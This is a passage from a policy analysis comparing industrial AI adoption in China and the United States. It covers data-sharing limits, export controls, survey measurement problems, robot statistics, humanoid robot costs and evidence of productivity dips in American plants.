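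However, machines produce readings whether or not anyone uses AI. An American steelworks that has never bought a model may have decades of furnace records. A working model adds feedback: a record of what it recommended, what the operators did and what happened next. In the earlier example of 10,000 steel parts, the inspection model raised 296 alarms, of which 198 were false. If an inspector checks them all, the plant gains 296 labelled images, many of them showing parts that the model misclassified. But nobody looks at the two cracked parts the model missed, so the plant can't use them to improve it unless a customer sends them back. A plant that dismissed its inspectors would lose most of its new labels.

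Open-weight models don't send data back to their developers, which is the bigger problem for the argument. If a chemical company runs Qwen on its own server to protect its recipes, Alibaba gets no data from the company's reactors. Luong describes the data as "proprietary", and data that a company keeps to itself improve only that company's models.

Production data can still move between plants and companies in several ways. A company with many plants can pool its own records, as Baosteel could across its four Shanghai furnaces. A supplier can learn from all its customers' data if their contracts allow it. The Shenyang team's furnace system runs at dozens of Chinese companies, so the team could in principle improve it for all of them without any steelmaker seeing a rival's records. This is probably the most realistic version of Luong's physical loop. American automation suppliers could do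 the same, as could companies such as Siemens that work in both countries. Companies can also sell or publish their data, which the Chinese government is trying to encourage.

### How much are extra data worth?

Luong notes that making models bigger brings diminishing returns, and treats this as a weakness of the American strategy. More data usually bring diminishing returns too. Researchers often describe a model's error with a formula like this:

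error = *e*₀ + *a* × *n*⁻ᵇ

Here *n* is the number of training examples, and *e*₀ is the error that would remain even with unlimited examples. The constant *a* sets the size of the remaining error, and *b* sets how quickly it falls as examples are added. Suppose an inspection model makes avoidable errors on 8 percent of parts after training on 1,000 images, and each tenfold increase in images halves this rate (so *b* is about 0.3). The rate would fall to 4 percent with 10,000 images, 2 percent with 100,000 and 1 percent with a million. The first 9,000 extra images would remove four percentage points of error, while the last 900,000 would remove only one.

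Now suppose China has 100 similar plants and the United States has 20, each with 10,000 images. If every plant keeps its images private, all 120 models have an avoidable error rate of 4 percent, and China gains nothing from having more plants. If each country pools its images, the rate falls to 1.0 percent in China and 1.6 percent in the United States. Pooling would therefore cut the American rate by 2.4 percentage points, while having five times as many plants would give China a further cut of only 0.6 points. Actual gains would be smaller in both countries, because differences in materials and equipment make one plant's records less useful in another.

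Rare failures are an important exception. One plant has only a handful of pump failures to learn from, far fewer than the number at which more examples stop helping, so a larger dataset would be most valuable here. But plants are likely to be especially reluctant to share breakdown records, which could alarm customers and help competitors.

Luong predicts that China's lead will keep growing. For that to happen, each improvement to the models would have to attract enough new factories, with new enough data, to offset the shrinking benefit of each additional record. *Two Loops* doesn't measure this. Its main factory example, the Guangdong plant that uses 5G cameras for inspection, also cut equipment repair rates by 20 percent. That is evidence that a model can help a factory, but it doesn't show that the factory's data improved a model anywhere else.

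### China's attempt to turn data into an asset

Luong reports that Tang Jie, a co-founder of the Chinese AI company Z.ai, wrote in the *People's Daily* in April 2025 that China's high-quality data were "fragmented and scattered" and that this had become a leading obstacle to better models.

In 2020 China's government formally made data a factor of production, alongside land, labour, capital and technology, and it has since tried to build a market for data. The USCC, which also published Luong's paper, reviews the results in *The People's Republic of Data* (2026). A 2022 policy separates the rights to hold data, to use them and to manage products made from them, but doesn't settle who owns them. A steelmaker and the supplier whose software records data from its furnace could therefore both have a claim. Under trial rules issued in July 2026, reviewers can confirm a company's rights after checking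 how it collected or processed the data.

Since January 2024, Chinese companies have also been able to record data as an asset on their balance sheets. If a steelmaker spends 10 million yuan cleaning and labelling its furnace records, American accounting rules would normally have it deduct the whole amount from that year's profit. In China, if it expects the data to be useful for five years, it can deduct 2 million yuan a year instead. It spends the same cash either way, but its reported first-year profit is 8 million yuan higher under the Chinese rules. This gives a steelmaker with thin margins a reason to organise its records, but not much reason to share them. The rules also initially value data at what they cost to produce, so a useless dataset can appear to be worth as much as an excellent one.

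Few companies have used the rules so far. By December 2025, 136 companies listed on mainland stock exchanges had recorded data worth 3.8 billion yuan (about $560 million), an average of roughly $4 million each. Some of the largest entries belonged to telephone companies and the AI company iFlytek. The companies classed most of the data as something to use or license rather than as inventory for sale. By March 2026, 417 unlisted companies had also recorded data. Over 300 of these were local state-owned firms, which had an incentive to make their debts look smaller relative to their assets. In June, regulators stopped approving new securities backed by data, partly because local governments' financing companies were using them to get around borrowing limits.

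The government is also sponsoring shared datasets for whole industries, with help from 26 ministries. Officials reported more than 500 petabytes of high-quality data by September 2025. That figure measures storage, and a few years of video of machines running normally could take up much of it while adding little to a model's performance. A new "AI-Ready" standard is more promising because it is based on whether a dataset measurably improves a model's performance.

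### Do factories share their data?

As far as the available evidence shows, Chinese companies mostly don't share or sell their internal data. USCC finds that they still treat it as a competitive advantage, and are unsure who owns it and whether selling it would break the rules. The state has set up exchanges where companies can list datasets, but many of the listings are duplicates or of poor quality. Four of the largest exchanges, in Guiyang, Shenzhen, Shanghai and Beijing, handled about 10 billion yuan in trades in 2023, while estimates of the whole Chinese data market exceed 200 billion yuan a year. Official exchanges handled or registered around 20 percent of transactions in 2024, up from under 5 percent in 2021, but this includes deals that companies made elsewhere and only registered there.

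Most data therefore still changes hands through private agreements between two companies. None of these figures separates factory data from other kinds, such as maps or credit records. A carmaker may be giving defect images to its inspection supplier under a contract that isn't counted in any statistics. Data shared this way could help the supplier's models, but it wouldn't create the common pool that Chinese policy aims for.

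Sharing data may be easier in steel than in a cluster of small rival firms. Much of China's steel comes from large state-owned groups, which can combine the records of their own mills, and the government plans to improve how state firms collect and share data.

Data sharing has gone furthest in robotics. The Chinese robot makers AgiBot and Fourier have published training datasets, and state-funded centres in Beijing, Tianjin, Shanghai and Hubei employ people to demonstrate movements for robots. The online retailer JD has launched an exchange for this kind of data. Such data is easier to share because people produce it for training, so it need not reveal a factory's recipes or defect rates. But foreign robot makers can use the published datasets too, which again makes it harder for China to keep the benefit to itself.

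USCC expects China's data policy to strengthen the advantage the country already has from its manufacturing base. Because the commission advises Congress on risks from China, one might expect it to stress Chinese strengths, so its findings about poor data and reluctant companies are more persuasive. Those findings weaken the central step of Luong's argument.

### Which factory uses need scarce chips?

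American export controls restrict China's access to the most advanced AI chips. Their effect on factories depends on the task.

| Use | Computing needed | Likely effect of the controls |
|---|---|---|
| Sensors and conventional controllers | Older, widely available chips | Almost none |
| Inspection or forecasting with a small model | A device by the machine or a server on site | Small |
| Fine-tuning a small model | A few hours on one AI chip | Small |
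| Agents that run on large models | Advanced chips in a data centre whenever they work | Higher costs, less capacity |
| Training new base models, including those for robots | Often thousands of advanced chips for long periods | Large |

A common rule of thumb shows how far apart these uses are:

training operations ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Fine-tuning a model with 3 billion parameters on 100 million tokens takes about 1.8 × 10¹⁸ operations. Luong estimates that training Qwen3-Max, a large Alibaba model from 2025, took 1.5 × 10²⁵, about 8 million times as many. The American company xAI used roughly 33 times as many for Grok 4 as Alibaba did for Qwen3-Max. An older chip could handle the fine-tuning, though it might take a day instead of an hour, so Luong is right that the controls do little to stop a Chinese factory from adapting and running a small model.

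A shortage of chips can still affect factories indirectly, because Chinese AI companies make the base models that factories adapt. Goujon and colleagues report that the leaders of these companies repeatedly name computing power as a main constraint on competing at the frontier. A shortage could therefore slow improvements for everyone who relies on their models. This would matter more to a plant that wanted a robot to handle unfamiliar objects than to one looking for cracks, which could keep using last year's model. Chinese factories could also turn to American open-weight models, just as American companies use Chinese ones.

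The controls will have a greater effect if factories come to depend on agents that run on large models. A small inspection model can run on one modest chip for years, but a company with thousands of busy agents would need data-centre capacity every day. China has plenty of computing capacity of some kinds but lacks the best chips. Luong notes that data centres in Gansu, Guizhou and Inner Mongolia were using only 20 to 30 percent of their capacity in 2025.

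Chinese companies also get around the controls by smuggling chips or renting computing power abroad. *The China syndrome threatens America's AI lead even with chip controls* (2026), a commentary on the Nvidia chief executive's testimony to Congress, puts the value of restricted Nvidia chips now in Chinese hands at $10 billion. In November 2026, the Commerce Department issued a rule on remote access that could make renting harder. Stricter enforcement would mainly affect AI developers and heavy users of large models, and would make little difference to a cement plant running a small model on its own server.

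China also has some leverage over AI in factories. Goujon and colleagues find that China dominates the supply of magnets, batteries and critical raw materials, which are all used in industrial robots. If Beijing restricted these exports, American manufacturers could still download open-weight models but might struggle to get robots to run them on.

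## How much AI factories use in China, the United States and other industrial economies

Published estimates of AI use in American manufacturing range from about 5 percent, the share of companies that had recently used AI to produce something, to nearly 48 percent, the share of workers who use generative AI in their jobs. Chinese estimates also differ widely, and their publishers say less about what they counted.

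### American manufacturers

| What the figure counts | Date | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Companies that used AI to produce goods or services in the past two weeks | Autumn 2025 | about 4.7% |
| Companies that used AI in any business function in the past two weeks | Autumn 2025 | about 12.2% |
| The same | February 2026 | 13.9% |
| Plants with any AI use | 2021 | 22.8% |
| Workers who use generative AI for their jobs | Second quarter of 2026 | 47.7% |

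The first three figures come from the Census Bureau's Business Trends and Outlook Survey, which covers businesses of all kinds. In November 2025, the bureau replaced a question about whether a business had used AI "in producing goods or services" with one about AI in any business function. It had worded the earlier question to leave out simple tasks such as drafting emails, according to its *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026).

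*Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy*, a Federal Reserve note (Allen, 2026), found that the share of manufacturers reporting AI use rose by 7.5 percentage points, or 159 percent, after the question was broadened, which implies a rise from about 4.7 to 12.2 percent. Few companies can have started using AI in the weeks between the two versions, so most of the increase must come from manufacturers that used AI only outside production, or didn't think of their use as production. By this estimate, about two in five manufacturers that used AI were using it in production. In professional services, such as law and engineering, the rate rose by only 47 percent, so about two in three users had already said yes to the narrower question.

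This is better evidence about factories than the more familiar ranking of business functions. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (Bonney, Breaux and colleagues, 2026) analysed a supplement to the same survey, conducted from November 2025 to February 2026, and found that 18 percent of companies used AI. Of those, 52 percent used it in sales and marketing, 45 percent in strategy and business development, and 41 percent in IT. Production, distribution and sourcing were among the least common uses. These are percentages of AI users, so only about 9 percent of all companies used AI in sales and marketing.

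The ranking also covers every industry, including businesses with no production line, such as restaurants and estate agencies. It would therefore lean towards office work even if manufacturers used most of their AI on the factory floor. The ranking alone can't show where manufacturers use AI, but the change in the question suggests that they use it mostly off the factory floor.

In February, 13.9 percent of American manufacturers used AI, the latest figure available. It comes from *AI Adoption in US Manufacturing Has Quadrupled Since 2023*, a summary of Census data by the software company Digit. Digit treats the increase from 1.8 percent in September 2023 as growth in AI use, but about 7.5 of the 12.1 points came from the survey's new question. The rate has probably risen since February. Among all American businesses, it rose from about 18 percent that month to 25.0 percent in the survey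 period ending November 1, according to Kent Applied's *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks*. If use among manufacturers grew at the same rate, about 19 percent of them now use AI.

The bureau changed the wording again in October 2026. After an executive order, it now asks about "Super Intelligence or SI" and explains that this used to be called AI (Willison, 2026, *The U.S. Census Bureau and “Super Intelligence”*). The change seems to have made little difference so far. The national rate was 24.6 percent in the last survey with the old term and 24.2 percent in the first with the new one.

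### Did AI use fall after 2021?

The plant survey that McElheran and colleagues analysed found AI in 22.8 percent of American plants in 2021, well above the share of manufacturing companies that reported it four years later. The two surveys measure different things, and manufacturers are very unlikely to have given up AI in the meantime.

One survey counts plants and the other counts companies. If 9 of 90 companies with a single plant and 5 of 10 companies with ten plants each use AI in all their plants, then 14 percent of the companies use AI but 31 percent of the plants do. The Census Bureau also designed the 2021 survey to study technology in manufacturing, so its respondents may have thought harder about what counts as AI than a manager filling in a short questionnaire about sales, prices and staffing every 12 weeks. The newer survey asks only about the past two weeks, so it would miss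 a model that a plant runs once a quarter.

Businesses were required to answer the 2021 survey, but only about 10 percent answered the newer one during the supplement. That survey still received about 117,000 responses, but a large sample doesn't remove the bias if AI users and non-users differ in their willingness to reply. If AI users were one and a half times as likely to answer as non-users, a reported rate of 18 percent would mean a true rate of about 13 percent. If non-users were one and a half times as likely to answer, the true rate would be about 25 percent. Statisticians can adjust for the size and industry of the companies that reply, but they can't adjust for interest in AI, because they don't observe it in the companies that don't reply.

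Neither survey's headline figure measures how much a manufacturer uses AI. When McElheran and colleagues weighted plants by how intensively they used AI, adoption was far lower than 22.8 percent, so most of the plants that had AI in 2021 were evidently not using it much.

### Workers and executives

Factory workers report much higher AI use than their companies do. Bick, Blandin and Deming (2026), in *Generative Artificial Intelligence, Adoption Rate for Work*, found that 47.7 percent of American manufacturing workers used generative AI for their jobs in the second quarter of 2026, up from 35.0 percent a year earlier. They surveyed individuals, and a large share of all workers are at large companies, which use AI more. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* found that weighting companies by their number of employees raised the national rate of AI use from 18 to 32 percent.

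Some workers also use AI even though their employer hasn't adopted it. A survey of workers would count a technician who uses a chatbot on his phone to ask about a fault code, but the manager who fills in the Census form may not know about it. Allen doubts that this hidden use still explains much of the difference between surveys, because executives report high rates too. In the Atlanta Fed's November 2025 survey of business leaders, companies employing 78 percent of the workforce had adopted AI.

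But firms that use AI often use it only a little. Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues (2026) surveyed nearly 6,000 senior executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia for *Firm Data on AI*. They found that 69 percent of firms used AI, but the executives themselves used it for an average of only 1.5 hours a week.

A regional survey by the Kansas City Fed falls between these extremes. Of the manufacturers it asked, 13 percent had started using AI since the beginning of 2025 and 12 percent had expanded their use. Another 8 percent planned to adopt it, and the remaining 67 percent said AI had not affected their strategy or plans. The true share of users could be higher than the 25 percent who had started or expanded, because a plant that installed an AI inspection camera in 2022 and changed nothing since might well have said AI had not affected its plans.

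### What the Chinese percentages count

More than 30 percent of China's above-scale manufacturers had adopted AI technologies by the end of 2025, according to data from the industry ministry, MIIT, reported by the state broadcaster CGTN. CGTN doesn't explain what counts as adopting AI.

It does describe a textile factory in Taicang, near Shanghai, that has connected more than 500 looms to a central AI system. The system monitors yarn tension and motor temperature, and adjusts 128 settings as the looms run. A mill whose only AI is a customer service chatbot might also have "adopted AI technologies", in which case each would add one company to the ministry's total.

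The market research firm IDC has published a much steeper rise, from 9.6 to 47.5 percent of industrial firms. Its second figure is so far above the ministry's 30 percent that the two were probably measuring different things or different companies. A fivefold increase is too fast for factories to have rebuilt their production around AI, because collecting data and connecting a model to machines takes a long time. The increase could plausibly come from chat assistants, pilot projects and AI features added through updates to existing software.

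A third pair of figures comes from the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a government research institute. According to a summary by the consultancy Sinolytics, the share of AI in manufacturing rose from 19.9 percent in 2024 to 25.9 percent in 2025, still behind research and marketing. This does not necessarily mean that a quarter of Chinese manufacturers use AI in production.

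The 25.9 percent figure is probably production's share of all the ways manufacturers use large language models, rather than the share of manufacturers that use them. Boullenois and colleagues cited a government research institute's finding that marketing, services and operations made up 74 percent of manufacturers' use of these models, and the two figures add up to almost exactly 100. If the 25.9 percent is a share of uses, it could rise even if the number of factories using AI stayed the same.

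On this reading, about a quarter of Chinese manufacturers' uses of large models were in production, while about two in five American manufacturers with AI used it to produce things. The first figure is a share of uses and the second is a share of manufacturers with AI, so they don't show that American factories are ahead. But at least for large language models, they fit poorly with the idea that Chinese manufacturers put AI on the factory floor while American ones put it in the office.

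### Does 30 percent beat 14 percent?

The ministry's figure for AI use among Chinese manufacturers, 30 percent, is a little over twice the latest American figure. Several differences between the two figures could explain some or all of the gap.

The American and Chinese figures differ most obviously in the size of the companies they cover. The American survey includes businesses with annual receipts of as little as $1,000, while the Chinese figure excludes manufacturers with revenue below about $3 million. Excluding small companies usually raises the share that use AI. Willison's chart of the Census data shows that 40.7 percent of American companies with at least 250 employees used AI in the summer and early autumn of 2026, compared with 23.3 percent of those with one to four.

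But the cut-off may matter less than it seems, because the American rate hardly varies among small companies. It was 21.1 percent for those with five to nine employees, 22.1 percent for those with 10 to 19, and 23.8 percent for those with 20 to 49. A typical Chinese manufacturer just above the official threshold has only about 11 employees, and leaving out American companies below that size would barely change the average. A cut-off of 50 employees would raise it from about 23 to 32 percent, if we weight the larger groups by number of companies. These rates cover all industries, and size may make more difference in manufacturing, where a model usually needs a large volume of production to pay for itself.

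The definition of AI use matters more. When the Census Bureau replaced one phrase in its question, the rate for American manufacturers became 2.6 times as high, a bigger change than the apparent gap between the two countries. A furniture maker with 60 employees, two of whom use a chatbot to write to foreign buyers, would count as a user under the Census Bureau's new question but not the old one. The survey of workers would count two users out of 60. It is unclear whether the company would be among China's 30 percent, because the ministry published that figure without a definition.

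People in China and the United States also have different incentives when they report AI use. The Chinese ministry that published the 30 percent figure is also running the campaign to raise it, and Chinese companies and local officials benefit from reporting progress. An American manufacturer gets nothing from the Census Bureau for reporting that it uses AI, and no American official has to meet a target. Executives may still exaggerate, however. Allen suggests that senior leaders now feel some pressure to report using AI to become more efficient.

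China could be well ahead of the United States in using AI in factories. A large plant in Jiangsu is under more pressure to try industrial AI than a similar plant in Ohio, and that pressure must have had some effect. But the available percentages can't establish how far ahead China is. Researchers could make a useful comparison by asking plants of the same size in both countries whether they use a model to inspect products, forecast faults or change a machine's settings, and for how much of their output.

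### Surveys that rank the countries differently

Some surveys use the same questions for people in China and the United States, which removes the problem of differing definitions. CSIS compared three of these surveys and found that they ranked the countries differently.

| Survey | What it measured | China | United States |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAS and Coleman Parkes, July 2024 | Organisations using generative AI | 83% | 65% |
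| McKinsey, March 2025 | AI use (Greater China and North America) | 56% | 57% |
| Microsoft, November 2025 | Working-age people using AI | 15.4% | 26.3% |

The only consistent finding across the surveys is that use is growing quickly. The first covers organisations and the last covers people, so both could be accurate. A country where most large companies have adopted AI could still have many farmers, drivers and shop workers who never use it. In Microsoft's figures, the ranking also depends on whether one compares rates or totals. Americans were more likely to use AI, but China had more users, about 150 million compared with about 58 million in the United States.

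None of the three surveys measured AI use in factories. The first would count a Chinese bank or an American insurer just as it would a steelworks. Using these surveys as evidence about manufacturing means assuming that factories in each country follow the national pattern. The American figures suggest they don't, since manufacturers there lag behind finance, information and professional services in AI use.

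### Industrial robots

Robots are much easier to count than AI. The International Federation of Robotics (IFR), the industry's trade body, collects annual figures using one definition for all countries. Chinese factories installed 354,000 industrial robots in 2025, or 59 percent of the world total, according to IFR's *Five Million Robots now Operate in Factories Globally* (2026). American factories installed almost 38,500, about a ninth as many, and the United States overtook Japan for second place.

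| Country | Robots installed in 2025 | Change from 2024 | Robots per 10,000 factory workers, latest available |
|---|---|---|---|
| China | 354,000 | +20% | 166 |
| United States | almost 38,500 | +12% | 307 |
| Japan | 36,219 | −19% | 419 |
| South Korea | 30,000 | −1% | 1,066 |
| Germany | under 25,000 | −8% | 469 |

The last column mixes figures from different years, and Japan's is the oldest. Even so, the countries rank in almost the reverse of their order in the first column. China installs by far the most robots but has the fewest per worker.

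Robotics 24/7's *Global robot density hits 162 units, up 118% since 2016* reported the federation's earlier figure for China, a density of 470, which put it third in the world, ahead of Germany and Japan. The federation later lowered the figure to 166 using updated employment data from China's National Bureau of Statistics, which counted many more workers. China had about 2.03 million robots in 2024, so a density of 470 would imply a factory workforce of roughly 43 million, while 166 implies about 122 million. Older articles that describe China as more automated than Germany rely on the smaller workforce estimate.

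The revised density also changes the comparison with the United States. The same calculation gives about 12.8 million American factory workers. By these counts, China installed about 29 robots for every 10,000 factory workers in 2025 and the United States about 30. China's manufacturing value added is only about 1.6 times the American figure, however, so its factories installed between five and six times as many robots per dollar of value added.

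China has far more factory robots than the United States, which matters for the argument that machines in factories generate the data for better models. But the two countries do not differ in robots per worker, which is the more relevant measure for judging whether Chinese manufacturers are unusually eager to replace labour.

China's new robots are also spread across several industries. Electronics factories installed 96,400 in 2025, carmakers 78,900 (up 38 percent), and metal and machinery companies 78,700 (up 44 percent), according to Xinhua's *China remains world's largest industrial robot market* (2026). Carmakers increased their installations during a price war, which is further evidence that thin margins don't stop large manufacturers from investing.

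Chinese suppliers provided 195,000 of the robots, or 55 percent, slightly below their 57 percent share in 2024. Foreign suppliers sold the rest, about 159,000, which is more than the total installed in the United States, Japan, South Korea and Germany. Much of the technology in Chinese factories is available to any manufacturer that can pay for it.

Robot numbers are a poor measure of AI use, however. The federation counts any automatically controlled arm that engineers can reprogram and that moves along at least three axes. A welding robot that repeats one path all day fits that definition without using an AI model. *Embodied AI* (Chang, Arcesati and Junusova, 2026), a report from the German research institute MERICS, describes most robots in Chinese factories as fixed machines built for a single purpose. A plant with 600 robots may therefore use less AI than a plant where a model controls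 a single kiln. The robots could make it easier to add AI later, since a camera and a model can guide an existing arm.

### How far humanoid robots have got

Humanoid robots depend on AI much more heavily, because they are meant to do tasks that nobody has programmed step by step. China made about 12,800 of them in 2025, roughly 90 percent of the world total, according to Chang and colleagues. That is one humanoid for every 28 industrial robots that Chinese factories installed. Many of the humanoids went to laboratories, warehouses and centres where people teach robots to move, so factories got even fewer.

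Humanoid robots in factories are mostly in small trials at a single point on the line. UBTech, a leading Chinese maker, is testing its Walker robots in electric car plants, where they sort materials, check quality and assemble simple components. Kepler's K2 carries loads of up to 30 kilograms. Midea uses a six-armed robot for assembly at its washing machine plant in Wuxi. Chinese humanoids still have difficulty with tasks that need fine control, such as fitting cables or inserting small parts. UBTech's founder says that humanoids in Chinese factories are only half as efficient as people.

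Humanoid robots also cost too much relative to the wages they would save. The average Chinese humanoid costs 300,000 to 500,000 yuan (about $42,000 to $70,000). Guotai Securities, a Chinese brokerage, calculated that the price would have to fall to 160,000 yuan for the robots to be commercially viable, because a worker costs about 80,000 yuan a year and a factory would want its money back within two years.

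Even that target depends on the robot doing as much as a worker. A 400,000-yuan robot that did half as much would save 40,000 yuan a year on one shift and take ten years to pay for itself. On three shifts it would take a little over three years, before repairs and electricity. In an American plant that paid $40 an hour for labour, the same robot would save about $40,000 a year on one shift and pay for itself in less than a year and a half. So if Chinese humanoids become reliable enough for factory work, and American manufacturers are free to buy them, the economic case for using them will be stronger in the United States than in China.

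Chinese makers of humanoid robots have the advantage in hardware. They can use the batteries, sensors and motors that the electric car industry already mass-produces, and Chang and colleagues find that some can build robots at less than half the price of foreign competitors. But they still rely on Nvidia for AI chips and software, and they look to American research for new ways of turning what a robot sees into movement. German and Japanese companies supply most of the special screws that allow precise positioning.

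### Germany, Japan and South Korea

If a large manufacturing sector were enough to bring AI into factories, Germany, Japan and South Korea should resemble China in how much their factories use it. Manufacturing makes up a larger share of the economy in all three than in the United States, and South Korea's share is close to China's. Their governments have also promoted digital factories. Germany launched its Industrie 4.0 programme in 2011, South Korea began subsidising smart factories for smaller manufacturers in 2014, and Japan launched Connected Industries in 2017 to encourage companies to share industrial data.

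The robot figures support only part of the prediction. All three countries have many more robots per worker than the United States or China. South Korea has 1,066 robots for every 10,000 workers, seven times the world average of 152, according to IFR's *New World Robotics Data by International Federation of Robotics reveal* (2026). A long history of making cars and electronics with well-paid workers evidently does lead to automation.

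It doesn't lead to the kind of growth China has had. In 2025 installations fell in all three countries but rose by a fifth in China. South Korea's annual installations have stayed at around 31,000 robots since 2019. The federation expects them to pick up from 2027, when new investments by carmakers take effect. India has a much smaller stock of robots, but its annual installations have grown by an average of 27 percent since 2020. Robot sales appear to follow the building and refitting of factories more closely than the size of the manufacturing sector, much as electric motors spread through American industry in the investment boom of the 1920s. This would also help explain China's figures, and it means a long slump in Chinese manufacturing investment could slow automation there whatever the government plans.

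Evidence on AI itself is more limited. The best-known German figure comes from a 2025 survey for ZVEI, the association of Germany's electrical and digital industry, in which about 20 percent of companies had integrated AI into production. The survey covered only industrial companies that already used AI, according to Industry Sourcing's *Industrial AI gains momentum, but the road to transformation is complex* (2025), so the share among all German industrial companies would be lower. If half of them used AI, for example, only one in ten would have it in production.

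Even among German companies that already used AI, about four in five did not use it in production, although Germany has about three times as many robots per worker as the world average. If Germany is typical, a large manufacturing sector and long experience with automation are not enough to bring AI onto the factory floor quickly.

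## What AI did to productivity in American and European plants

Manufacturers that use AI in production may become less productive before they improve, a pattern called the productivity J-curve. The most detailed evidence of this in factories comes from American plants that were using AI by 2021, before ChatGPT was released. European studies mostly find gains, but they cover many kinds of companies and usually measure productivity differently.

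### Two reasons for the dip

Part of the dip may exist only in the statistics. Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson (2018), in *The Productivity J-Curve*, pointed out that a company adopting a general-purpose technology has to build assets that hardly appear in its accounts, such as trained staff and new procedures. In simplified form:

measured productivity = (everything the plant produces − the unrecorded assets it builds) ÷ recorded inputs

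Suppose a plant normally makes $100 million of goods a year. In the first year of an AI project, its staff spend 5 percent of their time labelling data and learning the new system, so the plant makes only $95 million. Its measured productivity falls by 5 percent, although it has built know-how worth $5 million. If output later rises to $103 million with the same workers and machines, measured productivity will be 3 percent higher than before the project. That overstates the improvement, because the measure doesn't count the know-how as an input.

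Brynjolfsson and his co-authors estimated the value of these hidden assets from share prices. If investors value a company at more than the cost of its recorded assets, part of the difference may be know-how that came with its new equipment. In the published version of the paper, Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson (2021) calculated that American TFP at the end of 2017 was 15.9 percent higher than the official figure after including hidden assets related to computer hardware and software.

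The other cause of the dip is real disruption. *The Rise of Industrial AI in America* (McElheran, Yang and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of an AI system that learns the best settings for a production line by trying new ones. Some will be worse than the operators' existing settings, so the line produces less while the system learns. A plant may also keep its old line running or hold extra half-finished goods in case the new system fails.

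When a plant loses output because it spends time on training, it gets a useful asset in return. Extra scrap brings no such benefit, and a plant losing output this way needs enough money to keep going until the new system works.

### The American data

McElheran and her co-authors used two sets of Census Bureau data. For the first, they linked the 2021 plant survey from their study of adoption to production records. The average plant had about 170 employees and was 29 years old. The second covers about 55,000 manufacturing firms. The researchers compared each firm's results in 2012 and 2017, then followed the firms' growth until 2021.

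In the 2021 survey, plant managers reported how much they relied on AI in six activities: production scheduling, quality control, safety and environmental compliance, maintenance, logistics and sales forecasting. They also reported their use of particular technologies, such as machine vision and AI-enabled robots. The researchers turned each answer into a yes or no and put the answers on a common scale:

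standardised answer = (the plant's answer − the average answer) ÷ the standard deviation

The measure of AI use is the sum of each plant's standardised answers, rescaled so that the average plant scores 0 and one standard deviation equals 1. Standardising gives more weight to rare technologies. Before rescaling, a "yes" adds about 7.1 points to the total if 2 percent of plants use the technology, but only 2.5 points if 20 percent do. So one standard deviation of AI use doesn't correspond to a fixed number of models or machines.

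The survey had a separate question about predictive analytics (forecasts from ordinary statistical models), which 65 percent of plants used, so the researchers could separate the effect of AI from that of older software.

### A small average loss

AI appears to help plants in some comparisons and harm them in others. The table shows the difference associated with one standard deviation more AI use.

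| Comparison | Measure | Difference |
|---|---|---|
| Plants in 2021, allowing only for other data analysis tools | Value added | +10% |
| The same, also allowing for IT, size, energy use and industry | Value added | None detectable |
| The same, also allowing for management, skills, plant age and capital | TFP | −1.33% |
| The same firms in 2012 and 2017 | TFP | about −2% |
| Instrumental variable, 2021 | TFP | about −44% |

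The 10 percent advantage disappears because plants that used more AI were bigger and had more equipment. A vendor that compared its customers with other manufacturers could easily mistake that advantage for a benefit of AI.

The loss of 1.33 percent barely passes the usual test of statistical significance. Some of it may also have existed before the plants used AI, since plants with low productivity in 2019 were, if anything, slightly more likely to be using AI in 2021. The comparison of the same firms over time is more convincing on this point, because it removes permanent differences between firms, such as a bad location or long-standing poor management. It assumes, plausibly, that almost no firm used AI in 2012, but it can't rule out that firms turned to AI because they were already getting into trouble.

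### Where the 44 percent comes from

To get closer to cause and effect, the researchers looked for something that changed a plant's use of AI but had no other influence on its productivity. Economists call this an instrumental variable. They chose whether the manager had named a lack of AI expertise as an obstacle, which about 12 percent did. Plants whose managers didn't name it scored 0.083 standard deviations higher on AI use. They also had about 6 percent lower value added than comparable plants. Dividing one difference by the other gives the estimated effect on labour productivity, in logarithms:

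effect of one standard deviation of AI use = −0.064 ÷ 0.083 = −0.77

That is a fall of about 54 percent. When the researchers also accounted for the plant's capital, the effect was −0.587, a 44 percent fall in TFP. The same method gives a loss of about $11 million in profit, as much as the average plant earned.

These figures are so large partly because they are extrapolations. Having the expertise raised AI use by only about a twelfth of a standard deviation and was associated with a TFP difference of about 5 percent. The 44 percent is what a plant would lose if it increased its AI use by a full standard deviation and the losses grew in proportion.

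The estimate also applies only to marginal adopters, the roughly 3 percent of plants in the sample that use AI intensively if they have the expertise and otherwise don't. Compared with the average plant, they were 42 percent more likely to belong to a company with several plants but 60 percent less likely to be highly digitised. They had reasons to want AI but often lacked the data to make it work. A company that expects big gains will adopt AI anyway and hire the people it needs, so its results don't affect the estimate. The researchers also tried a different instrument, whether the manager said AI was already widely used at the plant, and found a small gain that was indistinguishable from zero.

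The main instrument may be flawed. A manager who complains about a lack of AI expertise has probably looked into using AI, and may run a better plant than one who has never considered it. In that case, the plants without the complaint would be less productive even if AI did no harm. The researchers checked this in workshops that make small custom orders and in companies with a single plant, two groups where expertise made no detectable difference to AI use. A sound instrument should be unrelated to productivity in these groups, and the researchers found no significant relationship. But each estimate has a margin of error of about 6 percentage points, so they could have missed a gap as large as the one in the full sample.

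The estimate has also changed since an earlier version of the paper, which put the loss at around 60 percentage points, according to MIT Sloan's *The ‘productivity paradox’ of AI adoption in manufacturing firms*. A loss of 1 to 2 percent is a better guide to the typical plant, and the 44 percent is best treated as a sign that AI can do serious harm in a plant that isn't ready for it.

### What changed inside the plants

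McElheran and colleagues also used the same instrument to estimate that a one-standard-deviation increase in AI use added about $2.9 million to the growth of a plant's stock of unfinished goods, raised its number of robots by about half, and cut its workforce by about 43 percent. These figures are extrapolations too, so their direction is more reliable than their size.

The increase in unfinished goods is the best evidence of real disruption. Lower profits could reflect either disruption or investment in know-how, because accountants deduct the cost of training staff as well as the cost of scrap, but a stock of half-made parts isn't an investment in know-how. Many American manufacturers have also spent decades reducing such stocks under "lean" production, a method from Toyota in which low stocks make faults visible quickly. Some of the increase may have come from the parts shortages of 2021,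 if these were worse at the plants that used AI.

Most of the losses were at plants at least 25 years old, and the estimated effect on TFP at younger plants was close to zero. Older plants that used more AI had also abandoned some structured management practices, such as reviewing performance figures with ordinary workers and making sure everyone knew the production targets.

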